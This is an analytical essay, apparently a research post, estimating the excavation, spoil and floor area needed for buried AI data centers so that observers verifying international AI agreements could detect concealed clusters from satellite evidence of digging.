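# Excavation, spoil and construction activity as signs of buried AI data centers

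## Why would a hidden data center be looked for by its digging?

Most data centers stand on the surface, and the largest are easy to see in commercial satellite images. A state that wanted to hide one could put it inside a mountain, but it would have to dig. Digging moves rock, brings in machines and trucks, and changes the ground in ways that satellites record. How much an outside observer can learn from these traces depends on the amount of rock, the length of the work, and what else in the area might explain them.

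### AI clusters and the agreements that would limit them

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips wired together to work on one problem. Developers use such clusters to train and run the most capable AI models. Analysts usually measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 entry in the research organisation's directory of data centers, describes, for example, a site in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, a capital cost of $9 billion and an IT load of 237 megawatts (MW). IT load is the electric power that the computing equipment itself draws, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Practically all of it turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of.

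Several groups of researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and have proposed international agreements to limit its development. Their proposals mainly regulate hardware, because inspectors can count chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three parts: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, preventing the diversion of newly made chips, and finding chips that are already outside the regime. They consider the first two tractable because inspectors can, as a last resort, cut the power to a known facility, and only a handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. They expect enforcement to fail first at the third part, which concerns undeclared data centers, which a party to an agreement should have reported but did not. If nobody can find these, inspectors can monitor only the facilities that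 the parties declare.

The smallest site that matters depends on the agreement. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit clusters above 10^19 operations per second, about 10,000 H100s. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s. Looking for excavation will not reveal a site with 16 chips, so the method can only help find sites in the upper part of this range.

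Enough chips are untraced to fill the upper part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's counts, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner, though the facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total. Investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million without a known owner. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

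### What gives a surface site away

Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat yet fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are normally found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of the rest. A row of towers beside a small hall therefore looks odd. At about 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at about 100 kW the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much harder to detect below that size.

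Koopmanschap and Barten's empirical support comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. They report that it recognised every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This is thin evidence for a threshold, because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW and the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

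An analyst who can recognise a data center in a satellite image also has to know which image to look at. Epoch AI usually starts its searches from public sources, then uses permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm what it has found. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or existing database. A government hiding a data center would make sure that it didn't appear in them either.

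If the owner tries to hide the data center, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They list active concealment among the topics their analysis leaves under-investigated.

Burial defeats the test based on cooling towers because the image no longer shows the small hall that made the towers look out of place. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name underground siting as a way to evade remote sensing, along with hidden cooling such as pumping the heat into a large body of water. The operator can also generate electricity on site instead of drawing it from the grid. Some power and cooling equipment will usually stay visible, but the operator has considerable freedom to choose its shape and position. Excavation allows less freedom,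 because a hall inside a mountain requires a cavity at least as large as the hall, and the excavated rock has to go somewhere. The exception is a hall built in an existing mine or tunnel.

### Why underground, and what the proposals say about it

A state could also hide its chips under the sea or in an ordinary-looking factory. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined the first option for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that power and cooling were manageable but maintenance was a serious obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common repairs in such clusters require a person to unplug a part, clean it and plug it back in. A technician can walk into a mine or a purpose-built cavity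 to do this, but cannot enter a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues therefore judge that a state is less likely to use underwater sites for evasion than underground or disguised ones.

They rate the disguised industrial building as easier still, since its deliveries and staff attract no attention and its construction leaves little to notice. This limits any search for digging, because a state that relies on such a disguise produces no heap of rock. However, a larger site needs a better disguise, since a warehouse that draws 150 MW needs a good explanation.

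According to the same study, optical satellites and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground at night and through cloud, are most useful during construction. Neither can detect a working data center 30 metres under water. The steel capsules have to come from a small number of shipyards, and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cable, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables. Teague and colleagues add that a cable laid before an agreement took effect would leave no distinguishing signature.

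For an underground site, an observer has no small fleet to watch, as there is with cable ships, because drilling rigs and dump trucks work in every country. But the digging leaves a heap of broken rock that stays where the trucks tipped it unless someone removes it, whereas a cable ship sails away. This lasting evidence could matter a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a regime really does control the supply of new chips, the search for hidden ones is necessary only when the agreement begins. Much of the digging would be over by then, so an observer would have to work from old images and what remains on the ground.

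General proposals for verification cover underground sites in a few lines each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that intelligence services already detect underground construction with geophysical sensing, which picks up physical effects such as vibration. They warn that these methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground work. They mainly recommend tracking chips instead of data centers, because advances in distributed training, in which one model is trained across several places, could let a state spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

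This is a good reason not to rely on excavation alone, but a weaker reason to ignore it. Chip tracking works best when inspectors have followed the chips since they left the factory, and it is too late to do that for the million or so whose location is unknown. Splitting the cluster makes each dig smaller and easier to overlook, but it does not obviously reduce the total amount of rock, since every site needs its own access tunnel. Scher and Thiergart themselves think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and excavation.

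Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, class satellite imagery as a supplementary method that a determined state could get around. They note in a footnote that building underground would probably cost more and require more accomplices, any of whom might talk. A tunnelling crew would add to their number. Wasil and colleagues illustrate the use of commercial imagery with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used it to identify new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. This example fits a little awkwardly with their own list of evasion techniques. Underground siting may well hide a finished facility from satellites, but the Lop Nur images showed the work while it was under way.

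None of these proposals appears to estimate how much rock building a buried data center would bring to the surface, and no later paper seems to do so. Without an estimate, a report of tunnelling in a remote valley is very weak evidence of a data center, since mines, railways and hydroelectric schemes also involve tunnelling. The observer needs to know whether the amount of digging fits a data center large enough to be worth hiding.

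### The vocabulary of digging, and three reference sites

Engineers first measure rock by its volume in place, meaning its volume before excavation, which equals the volume of the cavity it leaves. Spoil is the excavated material, and it takes up more room than the solid rock did because the broken pieces don't fit together as tightly. The bulking factor is the loose volume divided by the volume in place, and 1.5 is a convenient round value. A portal is the surface entrance of a tunnel. A cavern is an underground room much wider and higher than the tunnel that leads to it.

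Suppose a cavern is 100 metres long, 20 metres wide and 10 metres high, and a tunnel 200 metres long with a cross-section of 25 square metres connects it to the portal. The cavern has a volume in place of 20,000 cubic metres, and the tunnel adds 5,000. With a bulking factor of 1.5, the total of 25,000 cubic metres becomes 37,500 cubic metres of spoil. A truck that holds 15 cubic metres would need 2,500 trips to remove it. Spread three metres deep, the spoil would cover 1.25 hectares, almost two football pitches. A satellite can record the portal, the trucks and the heap, but not the cavern. The cavern's floor of 2,000 square metres matches the footprint of the 10 MW building described earlier, but a working site needs more rooms for power and cooling, so these figures illustrate the terms and do not estimate a real excavation.

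Three sizes of data center serve as reference sites for such estimates. The smallest has an IT load of 10 MW, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of unconcealed surface buildings to start failing. The middle one, at 150 MW, corresponds to the 100,000 H100s that Teague and colleagues consider, which is the top of the range in which a concealed site cannot be ruled out. The largest, at 1,000 MW, is about the size of the biggest AI data center now in operation, xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, though its IT load is somewhat lower if that figure includes cooling. A 1,000 MW site would also hold most or all of the million unaccounted-for chips, which makes it a sensible upper limit.

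The number of chips each load supports is less certain than the load itself. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100. For 100,000 H100s, Scher and Thiergart estimate roughly 130 MW, while Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW, with 70 MW for the chips and the remainder for the network switches and the rest of the servers. Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The table applies three of these ratios to the reference sites.

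| IT load | H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each | At Omaha's 2026 ratio | At Omaha's projected 2028 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700 | 8,400 | 23,000 |
| 150 MW | 100,000 | 126,000 | 340,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 670,000 | 840,000 | 2.3 million |

Megawatts are a steadier measure of a buried site than chips are. If Epoch AI's projection holds, an operator could nearly triple a cavern's computing power within two years by replacing its chips, using the same supply of electricity and possibly without removing more rock.

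## How much floor space does a megawatt of AI computing need?

The racks that hold a megawatt of AI chips would cover less than half a parking bay. Aisles for technicians and rooms for power and cooling equipment take up most of a data center's floor. In one current design, the computing hall makes up about 15% of the floor space. The size of a buried site therefore depends mainly on how much of the other 85% the operator puts underground.

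### From the rack to the hall

A rack is a steel cabinet that holds servers. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 fills one rack with 72 AI chips that work as a single unit. Lenovo, which sells a version, rates it at 135 kilowatts (kW), with peaks of up to 155 kW. The cabinet is 0.6 metres wide, 2.29 metres high and, with an extension frame, 1.2 metres deep, so it covers 0.72 square metres. At 135 kW each, between seven and eight racks draw a megawatt and cover about 5.3 square metres.

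Nvidia says the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the same rack footprint, but it draws much more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, and 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives a range of about 190 to 230 kW or more. At 227 kW per rack, a megawatt of racks covers 3.2 square metres.

Nvidia plans a far denser rack, called Kyber, for the second half of 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the rack would consume 600 kW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) reports that one system holds up to 144 of the new Rubin Ultra chips. But Nvidia has exhibited the rack with a second cabinet, called a "sidecar", beside it, and Data Center Dynamics photographed the pair. If the two take up as much floor as two of today's cabinets,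 a megawatt needs 2.4 square metres, and the saving in floor space is much smaller than the jump to 600 kW suggests.

The computing racks also need network switches, storage and management servers, which go in separate racks. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109*, a model plan for the GB300's predecessor, the GB200, has 48 computing racks at 132 kW and 48 networking racks at 22 kW, for an IT load of 7.4 MW. The networking racks take up half the positions but draw a seventh of the power. At 0.72 square metres each, the 96 racks occupy about 9 square metres per MW.

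The hall that holds the cabinets measures 510 square metres, or 69 square metres per MW, so the cabinets cover less than 14% of its floor. Much of the rest goes to aisles and cooling equipment. Liquid removes 87% of the heat from the computing racks, but the other 13% goes into the air, as does the heat from the networking racks. The hall therefore needs enclosed aisles 1.8 metres wide to collect the hot air, and walls of fans to cool it. It also has coolant distribution units, which transfer heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water circuit. One unit, with a capacity of up to 1.8 MW, can serve eight GB300 racks, according to the data sheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026).

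Repairs also limit how tightly an operator can pack the racks. A single tray of chips weighs 29 kg, so Lenovo asks customers to keep a mobile lift on site. A technician needs room to roll the lift up to any rack and pull a tray out. Lenovo also recommends stocking spare trays equal to 2% of the order.

An older plan, Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, includes a room for 16 computing racks at 73 kW and 16 networking racks at 40 kW, which needs 88 square metres per MW. In both plans, a cabinet and its share of aisles and cooling equipment take up about five square metres of hall. Although the two rooms are not quite comparable, because the older plan places the coolant units in a corridor outside, the agreement suggests that the hall area needed per MW is inversely proportional to the average power per cabinet.

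The table applies this rule to all three generations. It assumes 5.3 square metres of hall per cabinet, as in the newer plan, and one 22 kW networking rack for every computing rack.

| Square metres per MW of IT load | GB300 NVL72 (135 kW) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (227 kW) | Kyber (600 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing racks alone | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Computing and networking racks | 9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Whole hall | 68 | 43 | 26 |

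The result depends heavily on the number of networking racks. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 8 management racks for 16 computing racks, while GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 12 for 8. At these ratios, and still assuming 22 kW per management rack, the hall would need 55 square metres per MW for GB300 and 51 for Vera Rubin, so the newer generation would save little space. However, the Vera Rubin unit contains half as many chips, and a large cluster could probably share some management racks among several units. The real saving is therefore likely to be between this estimate and the earlier one.

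### The rooms around the hall

The overall space in Schneider Electric's newer plan is 3,509 square metres, or 475 per MW. Subtracting the hall leaves 406 square metres per MW for everything else, almost six times the area of the hall. Schneider does not break this figure down by room or state whether it includes the outdoor chillers and fluid coolers.

Most of the equipment outside the hall belongs to what engineers call powertrains. A powertrain begins with a transformer, which lowers the voltage of the incoming supply, and a diesel generator for emergencies. These feed switchgear, which connects, protects and disconnects the circuits, and then an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries and electronics provide power until the generator starts. The plan has four 3 MW powertrains for the computers, with five minutes of battery power, and two 1.5 MW powertrains for the cooling. The water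 store that keeps the cooling going for five minutes is small by comparison, at 57 cubic metres.

Denser racks barely shrink these rooms, since a megawatt needs the same transformers and batteries whether it feeds seven racks or two. If the 406 square metres stay constant, the whole facility needs about 470 square metres per MW with GB300, 450 with Vera Rubin and 430 with Kyber. The hall shrinks by more than 60% over the three generations, but the total falls by only 9%.

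The supporting equipment is becoming somewhat more compact too. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #020*, a 6.9 MW plan for GB200 racks, uses 12 coolant distribution units and 24 power distribution units. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #028*, a 5 MW plan for GB300 racks, uses 4 and 8, about half as many per MW. The individual units are larger, so the floor space they occupy probably falls by less than half. Nvidia is preparing an 800-volt direct-current supply for its Kyber racks, which should change the electrical rooms again. But the company has yet to build these racks in quantity, and how much floor space the change will save is not yet known.

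When an operator replaces old chips with new ones in an existing cavern, the new racks take up less of the hall. The operator can fill the vacated floor with more of these racks only if the site also gets more electrical and cooling equipment, and the rooms for that equipment are likely to fill up before the hall does.

A state hiding a training cluster could also save space by leaving out the spare powertrains in a commercial plan. Schneider's design includes spares to meet Tier III, an industry standard under which technicians can service any part without shutting the site down. Its six powertrains can together carry 15 MW, but the site's peak demand is 10.5 MW. Removing one of the four for the computers and one of the two for the cooling would cut capacity by 30%, to match peak demand. Even if powertrains filled all the space outside the hall, this would save only about 120 square metres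 per MW, so the site would still need at least 350 square metres per MW. The operator would have to stop the site for maintenance, but that may be tolerable, since Meta trained Llama 3 despite frequent interruptions.

### What can stay on the surface

An operator can save further floor space underground by leaving equipment outside. The cooling plant is the obvious candidate because the heat has to leave the mountain anyway. In modern AI data centers, cooling equipment already stands around the building or on its roof, according to Epoch AI's methodology, quoted by 404 Media. The cooling plant doesn't have to be near the hall, since pumps can move the heat through pipes.

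Newer racks make this easier because they tolerate warm coolant. Lenovo allows a supply temperature of up to 45°C and notes that a site may not need chillers. In Schneider Electric's plan, water in the main circuit leaves the fluid coolers at 37°C and returns at 47°C. Outdoor air can cool water that warm in most climates, so the surface plant can consist of large radiators with fans. But warmer coolant has to flow faster. A GB300 rack needs 59 litres a minute at 25°C and 119 at 40°C, so the operator needs larger pipes and pumps, which offset part of the saving on chillers.

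Generators are also easier to run outdoors, because an underground diesel generator needs a large supply of fresh air and an exhaust shaft as well as a room. Generators can be far from the computers. 404 Media reports that xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi. Transformers can also be far away, but a lower voltage means a higher current for the same power, so the operator needs thicker cables if the last step down in voltage happens outside.

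The racks, coolant distribution units and final stage of power distribution have to stay together underground, and they need perhaps 100 square metres per MW. The rest of the equipment can either go underground, which requires excavating more rock, or stay on the surface, where it can be seen.

### Cables, galleries and upper floors

AI chips exchange data constantly during training, so their operators want them close together. The distance limit is tightest for chips within a rack. According to Lenovo, copper cables at the back of the GB300 rack connect every chip to every switch, and this fast network ends at the rack. Copper can carry signals at such speeds for only a few metres, which is one reason Nvidia packs the chips so densely.

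Connections between racks use optical fibre, which gives the builder more freedom over distance. Light travels about 200 metres through glass in a microsecond, so an extra 100 metres of fibre adds about half a microsecond of delay. Cheaper optical links typically reach 50 to 100 metres, and more expensive ones reach 500 metres or more.

These distances hardly constrain a small site. At 68 square metres per MW, a 10 MW hall would fit into a square with sides of 26 metres. A 150 MW hall needs about 10,000 square metres. On the surface, that could be a square with sides of 100 metres, but underground the need to support the roof limits the width. In a single gallery 20 metres wide, the hall would be half a kilometre long, and a 1,000 MW hall would be 3.4 kilometres long. A designer would therefore divide a large hall among parallel galleries and run fibre through cross passages, though the rock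 left between the galleries lengthens the cables.

Stacking the racks on two floors halves the length of the galleries and can bring the racks closer together. This reduces the cavern's area as seen from above but not the total floor area needed. The cabinets are only 2.3 metres high, so a cavern ten metres high should have room for two levels, even with pipes, power rails and hot-air ducts above the cabinets. The main difficulty is weight. By Lenovo's figures, the cabinet, computing trays and switch trays of one GB300 rack weigh 860 kg before the power supplies and coolant, or well over a tonne per square metre of cabinet footprint. An upper floor has to carry this load and leave space for the lift.

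### Which megawatt, and which area?

Published figures for area per megawatt can differ several-fold for the same building, depending on what is counted. Schneider Electric's newer plan has an IT load of 7.4 MW, but the facility can draw 10.5 MW at its peak, when the cooling works hardest. Its overall space is therefore 475 square metres per MW of IT load, or 334 per MW of peak power. The gap between IT load and total power is much smaller when averaged over a year. Schneider expects a power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computers, of 1.12 in San Francisco and 1.15 in Dallas.

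If an owner advertises a "1,000 MW" site and means peak power, the computers may draw only about 700 MW. Supermicro allots 5 MW to 16 Vera Rubin racks, although at 227 kW each they need only 3.6 MW. The rest has to cover networking and storage and, presumably, cooling.

Area is just as ambiguous. Floor area includes every storey of a building, footprint is only the ground it covers, and site area also includes roads, yards and substations. Site area is a poor guide to the size of an underground hall, which needs no lawn or car park.

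Koopmanschap and Barten take a figure of 2,000 square metres for 10 MW from Clymer's work on satellite images. That is 200 square metres per MW, less than half of Schneider Electric's figure, partly because it covers only the building and the cooling plant stands outside. Even so, it is tight for H100s. Schneider's older plan also includes 40 kW air-cooled AI racks and 15 kW networking racks. At 3.8 to 5.3 square metres per cabinet, a hall with this mix would need roughly 110 to 150 square metres per MW. That would leave at most 90 square metres per MW for the electrical rooms, so a building of this size must have a second floor or keep most of its power equipment outdoors too. Clymer's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to a stripped-down building, but too low for a self-contained site.

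A recent proposal for an underground data center looks even more compact. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that The Renaissance System, an American company founded in 2026, presented a design in October of that year for up to 1,000 MW of IT load on 30 acres. That is about 121 square metres of land per MW. At Schneider's 475 square metres of floor per MW, the building would need four full storeys across the entire site, and it would also have to house its own power supply, because the company wants to operate without the grid. The company describes its performance figures as design targets and hopes to sign its first contracts in early 2027. The proposal shows how little land a deep building might occupy, but it is not evidence that a megawatt needs only 121 square metres of floor.

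### A low, a central and a high figure

For a buried site, the useful measure is underground floor area per MW of IT load, counting every storey. The low figure is 100 square metres per MW, assuming that the generators, transformers, cooling plant and most of the batteries are on the surface or absent. About 45 square metres of that is a hall of Vera Rubin racks, and slightly more is for power distribution, pumps and passages. None of the published plans is this compact.

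The central estimate is 300 square metres per megawatt, including 70 for a hall with GB300 racks. The other 230 are a little over half of Schneider's allowance for supporting rooms. This assumes that the operator omits the spare powertrains and puts the cooling plant and some transformers outside. The fraction is a judgement, because no published plan shows how much floor each item takes. The total is between Clymer's 200 square metres and the 350 or more that Schneider's plan would need without spares.

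The high figure is 600 square metres per MW. It consists of Schneider's 475, about 60 for older, air-cooled chips, and the rest for the stores, workshops and staff rooms of an isolated site. Schneider's older plan uses 801, but about a quarter of its load comes from ordinary 12 kW racks, which a hidden AI cluster would have little reason to include.

The table multiplies these figures by the three IT loads. This is reasonable because manufacturers build large sites by repeating a standard block. Supermicro, for instance, offers to scale its 5 MW unit up to a gigawatt.

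| IT load | Low (100 m² per MW) | Central (300 m² per MW) | High (600 m² per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 m² | 3,000 m² | 6,000 m² |
| 150 MW | 15,000 m² | 45,000 m² | 90,000 m² |
| 1,000 MW | 100,000 m² | 300,000 m² | 600,000 m² |

Most of the sixfold range comes from the operator's choices about spare equipment and the surface plant, and the chip generation matters much less. Switching from GB300 to Kyber racks would lower the central figure only from 300 to about 260 square metres per MW. Using H100s would raise it to between 340 and 380, and a state hiding chips it bought before an agreement may well have many of them.

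## How much rock has to come out to make that space?

A buried AI data center needs about 3,600 cubic metres of excavation, measured in place, for each megawatt of IT load. The true figure could be as low as 800 or as high as 12,000, depending mostly on how much equipment the operator puts underground. The estimate is the product of three numbers:

*volume in place per MW = floor area per MW × excavated height × overhead factor*

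Since the floor area counts every storey, the height is the average height per storey, including the space under the roof. The overhead factor is the volume of the whole excavation divided by the volume of the halls alone. It accounts for access tunnels, ventilation shafts, galleries for pipes and cables, and the lining. The central estimate uses 300 square metres of floor, a height of 8 metres and an overhead factor of 1.5. The height and overhead factor are based mainly on caverns built for other purposes.

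### How wide and high a hall can be

Rock is full of cracks, which engineers call joints, and the roof of a cavern consists of the blocks between them. The roof stays up because pressure in the surrounding rock squeezes these blocks together, like the stones of an arch. A wider roof crosses more joints, so more blocks can come loose. Builders secure them with steel bolts and sprayed concrete. According to the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Guide to Cavern Engineering* (2018), the Hong Kong government's handbook for designers, the cost of support rises faster with width in caverns than in surface structures.

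Hong Kong has strong granite and volcanic rock, and its widest cavern spans 27 metres. The world's widest cavern in public use, an ice hockey hall at Gjøvik in Norway, spans 61 metres, but widths of 13 to 25 metres are much more common. The oil caverns under the seabed at Jurong in Singapore are 20 metres wide, as is a cold store in Bergen, Norway. The cold store has a concrete floor, but its roof and walls have only bolts and no lining.

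A fault or a band of weathered rock can rule out halls of such widths. Good rock can also cause problems near the surface. At two Hong Kong metro stations, flat-lying cracks left parts of the roofs flatter and less stable than the designers intended. The Geotechnical Engineering Office considers these cracks unlikely below about 30 metres. An observer who knows the local geology can therefore roughly estimate how wide the halls could be. In poor rock, the builder would probably need narrower tunnels and more of them.

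The usual starting point for a cavern roof is an arch that rises by a fifth of the span. The average height is then the wall height plus about a seventh of the span. A hall 15 metres wide with 6-metre walls therefore has an average height of just over 8 metres, which is the central assumption.

Walls 6 metres high leave room for the pipes and ducts above the cabinets. SUNeVision's *State-of-the-art Greenfield Data Centre*, a data sheet for a surface site in Hong Kong, gives a floor height of 5 metres, with 4.6 metres clear. An underground hall also needs drainage and some protection from dripping water. Norway's national archives, in a cavern in Oslo, have a screen under the roof to protect against drips.

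Adding a second storey saves height because both floors share one arch. A cavern 20 metres wide with 9-metre walls has an average height of nearly 12 metres, or about 6 metres per storey, which is the low assumption. The Oslo archives fit four storeys into a cavern 15 metres high, though shelves of documents need less headroom than racks with hot-air ducts above them. The walls are the main obstacle to going higher. A flat vertical wall gets little of the support an arch provides, so high walls tend to be unstable and expensive to secure.

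The high assumption, 10 metres, corresponds to a single-storey hall 25 metres wide with 6.5-metre walls. The arch of a hall this wide rises 5 metres. The builder needs less hall length but has to remove a lot of rock above the equipment.

### The rock left between the halls

Parallel halls need pillars of rock between them to carry the weight of the mountain. The Geotechnical Engineering Office gives a typical pillar width of 0.5 to 1 times the hall's span or height, whichever is greater. Halls 15 metres wide and 9 metres high would therefore typically have pillars 7.5 to 15 metres wide.

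The pillars enlarge the site without adding spoil, apart from the rock from passages between the halls. At 150 MW, the central estimate of floor area is 45,000 square metres, enough for ten halls 15 metres wide and 300 metres long. With the thickest pillars, the group would be 285 metres across and occupy 8.6 hectares, nearly twice the floor area. At 1,000 MW, the same layout would need 67 halls and be 2 kilometres across.

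A builder could reduce this width by placing some of the halls above others, but the rock between levels should normally be at least as thick as the largest span or height. For early planning, the Geotechnical Engineering Office also recommends that the rock above the roof be at least half as thick as the span. That is only 7.5 metres for these halls, so almost any hill is high enough, but many aren't wide enough for a 1,000 MW site.

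### Tunnels, shafts and lining

Existing caverns give some idea of the overhead factor. The table compares four of them. Their dimensions come from the Geotechnical Engineering Office, except those of the Stanley halls, which come from the Civil Engineering and Development Department's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary*. No cross-sections are available for the tunnels at Jurong and Stanley, so the table uses the 39 square metres of the tunnel at Kau Shat Wan as an assumed value for both.

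| Facility | Halls (m³) | Tunnels and shafts (m³) | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurong oil store, first phase | 1,470,000 | 440,000 | 1.3 |
| Stanley sewage works, Hong Kong | 63,000 | 18,000 | 1.3 |
| Kau Shat Wan explosives depot, Hong Kong | 23,000 | 35,000 | 2.5 |
| West Island Line explosives store, Hong Kong | 1,800 | 9,400 | 6.3 |

The explosives stores have high factors partly because their chambers are small and the designers spread them out in case one blew up. A data center doesn't need that separation, so its factor should be closer to those of the oil store and the sewage works. However, it has to remove far more heat than either, which requires galleries for large pipes, and its technicians need fresh air and escape routes.

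Lining a hall also requires extra excavation, and blasting usually breaks some rock beyond the planned outline. If together these add 30 centimetres of excavation at the walls and roof of a 15-metre hall, the volume increases by 7 or 8%. These additions justify raising the central factor from 1.3 to 1.5. The low case keeps 1.3, and the high case uses 2 for a site with long tunnels or widely separated halls.

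The factor also depends on the size of the site. An access tunnel has to be wide enough for a truck and reach the same distance into the mountain whether it serves one hall or ten. The central factor of 1.5 is therefore probably too high at 1,000 MW and may be too low at 10 MW.

### The estimate for the reference sites

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area per MW | 100 m² | 300 m² | 600 m² |
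| Height per storey | 6 m | 8 m | 10 m |
| Overhead factor | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Volume in place per MW** | **780 m³** | **3,600 m³** | **12,000 m³** |
| 10 MW site | 11,000 m³ | 36,000 m³ | 120,000 m³ |
| 150 MW site | 117,000 m³ | 540,000 m³ | 1.8 million m³ |
| 1,000 MW site | 780,000 m³ | 3.6 million m³ | 12 million m³ |

The low figure for 10 MW does not follow the formula, which would give 7,800 cubic metres. That would leave only 1,800 cubic metres for tunnels, enough for about 70 metres at a cross-section of 25 square metres, which would hardly get the hall into the mountain. The low figure instead assumes 200 metres of the same tunnel, for a total of 11,000 cubic metres.

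The central estimate for a 1,000 MW site is that 3.6 million cubic metres would have to be excavated. That is almost twice the excavation for Jurong's first phase and more than a third of the combined volume of Helsinki's 400 or so underground premises, which the Civil Engineering and Development Department puts at 9.5 million cubic metres.

Floor area affects the result most. With the other two terms at their central values, increasing it from 100 to 600 square metres increases the volume from 1,200 to 7,200 cubic metres per MW. Varying only the height gives 2,700 to 4,500, and varying only the overhead factor gives 3,100 to 4,800. Clymer's lower figure of 200 square metres gives 2,400 cubic metres.

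The operator's choices tend to go together, so all three terms could be at their lowest or highest at once. A state that leaves its transformers outside to save space would probably also stack its racks on two floors and keep its tunnels short. This makes the low case more plausible than it would be if the three terms varied independently.

The operator has little financial reason to dig less. In the 2011 Hong Kong study, the engineering firm Arup estimated that a concrete-lined cavern would cost HK$2,500 to 3,500 per cubic metre, or roughly US$320 to 450. At 3,600 cubic metres per MW, the cavern would cost $1.2 to 1.6 million per MW, compared with about $38 million per MW for the surface data center in Omaha. Even if excavation now costs three times as much as it did in 2011, it would add only about an eighth to the total cost. A state would have better reasons to dig less if it were short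 of time or afraid of being seen.

### Designs for purpose-dug data centers

Most underground data centers occupy old mines or bunkers, so their volume depends on the space that was available rather than the space the equipment needed. Eccus, a Swiss company founded in 2020, offers to excavate new space. Its standard design is a tube 13 metres across and up to 150 metres long, about 30 metres below the surface. Andrew Bourget, the tunnelling engineer behind the company, told Data Center Dynamics that this size is about right for 2 MW.

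Such a tube has a volume of 19,900 cubic metres, or about 10,000 per MW, excluding the lift shaft and the emergency exit. This is nearly three times the central estimate. Most of the difference is due to the equipment. A single floor across the full width of the tube would have 1,950 square metres, or 975 per MW. Figures from Eccus's French partner, APL, imply a similar ratio. According to Data Center Dynamics, APL expects a 2,000-square-metre site to supply 22 gigawatt-hours of heat a year, an average of 2.5 MW, or 800 square metres per MW.

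At 300 square metres per MW, the same tube would hold 6.5 MW on one floor and need about 3,100 cubic metres of excavation per MW, plus the shafts. That is reasonably close to the central estimate, although a round tube wastes height, since it averages 10 metres high and much of that is too narrow for racks.

A Swiss pilot project gives almost the same result as the original Eccus design. *Data centres* (Smith, 2023) describes a demonstration room in the Hagerbach Test Gallery with six racks, 50 square metres of floor and a capacity of 40 kW, or 1,250 square metres per MW. At an excavated height of 8 metres, that would be 10,000 cubic metres per MW, excluding access tunnels. But each rack has less than 7 kW, about a twentieth of the power of a GB300 rack, and the room was only a model that never went into operation.

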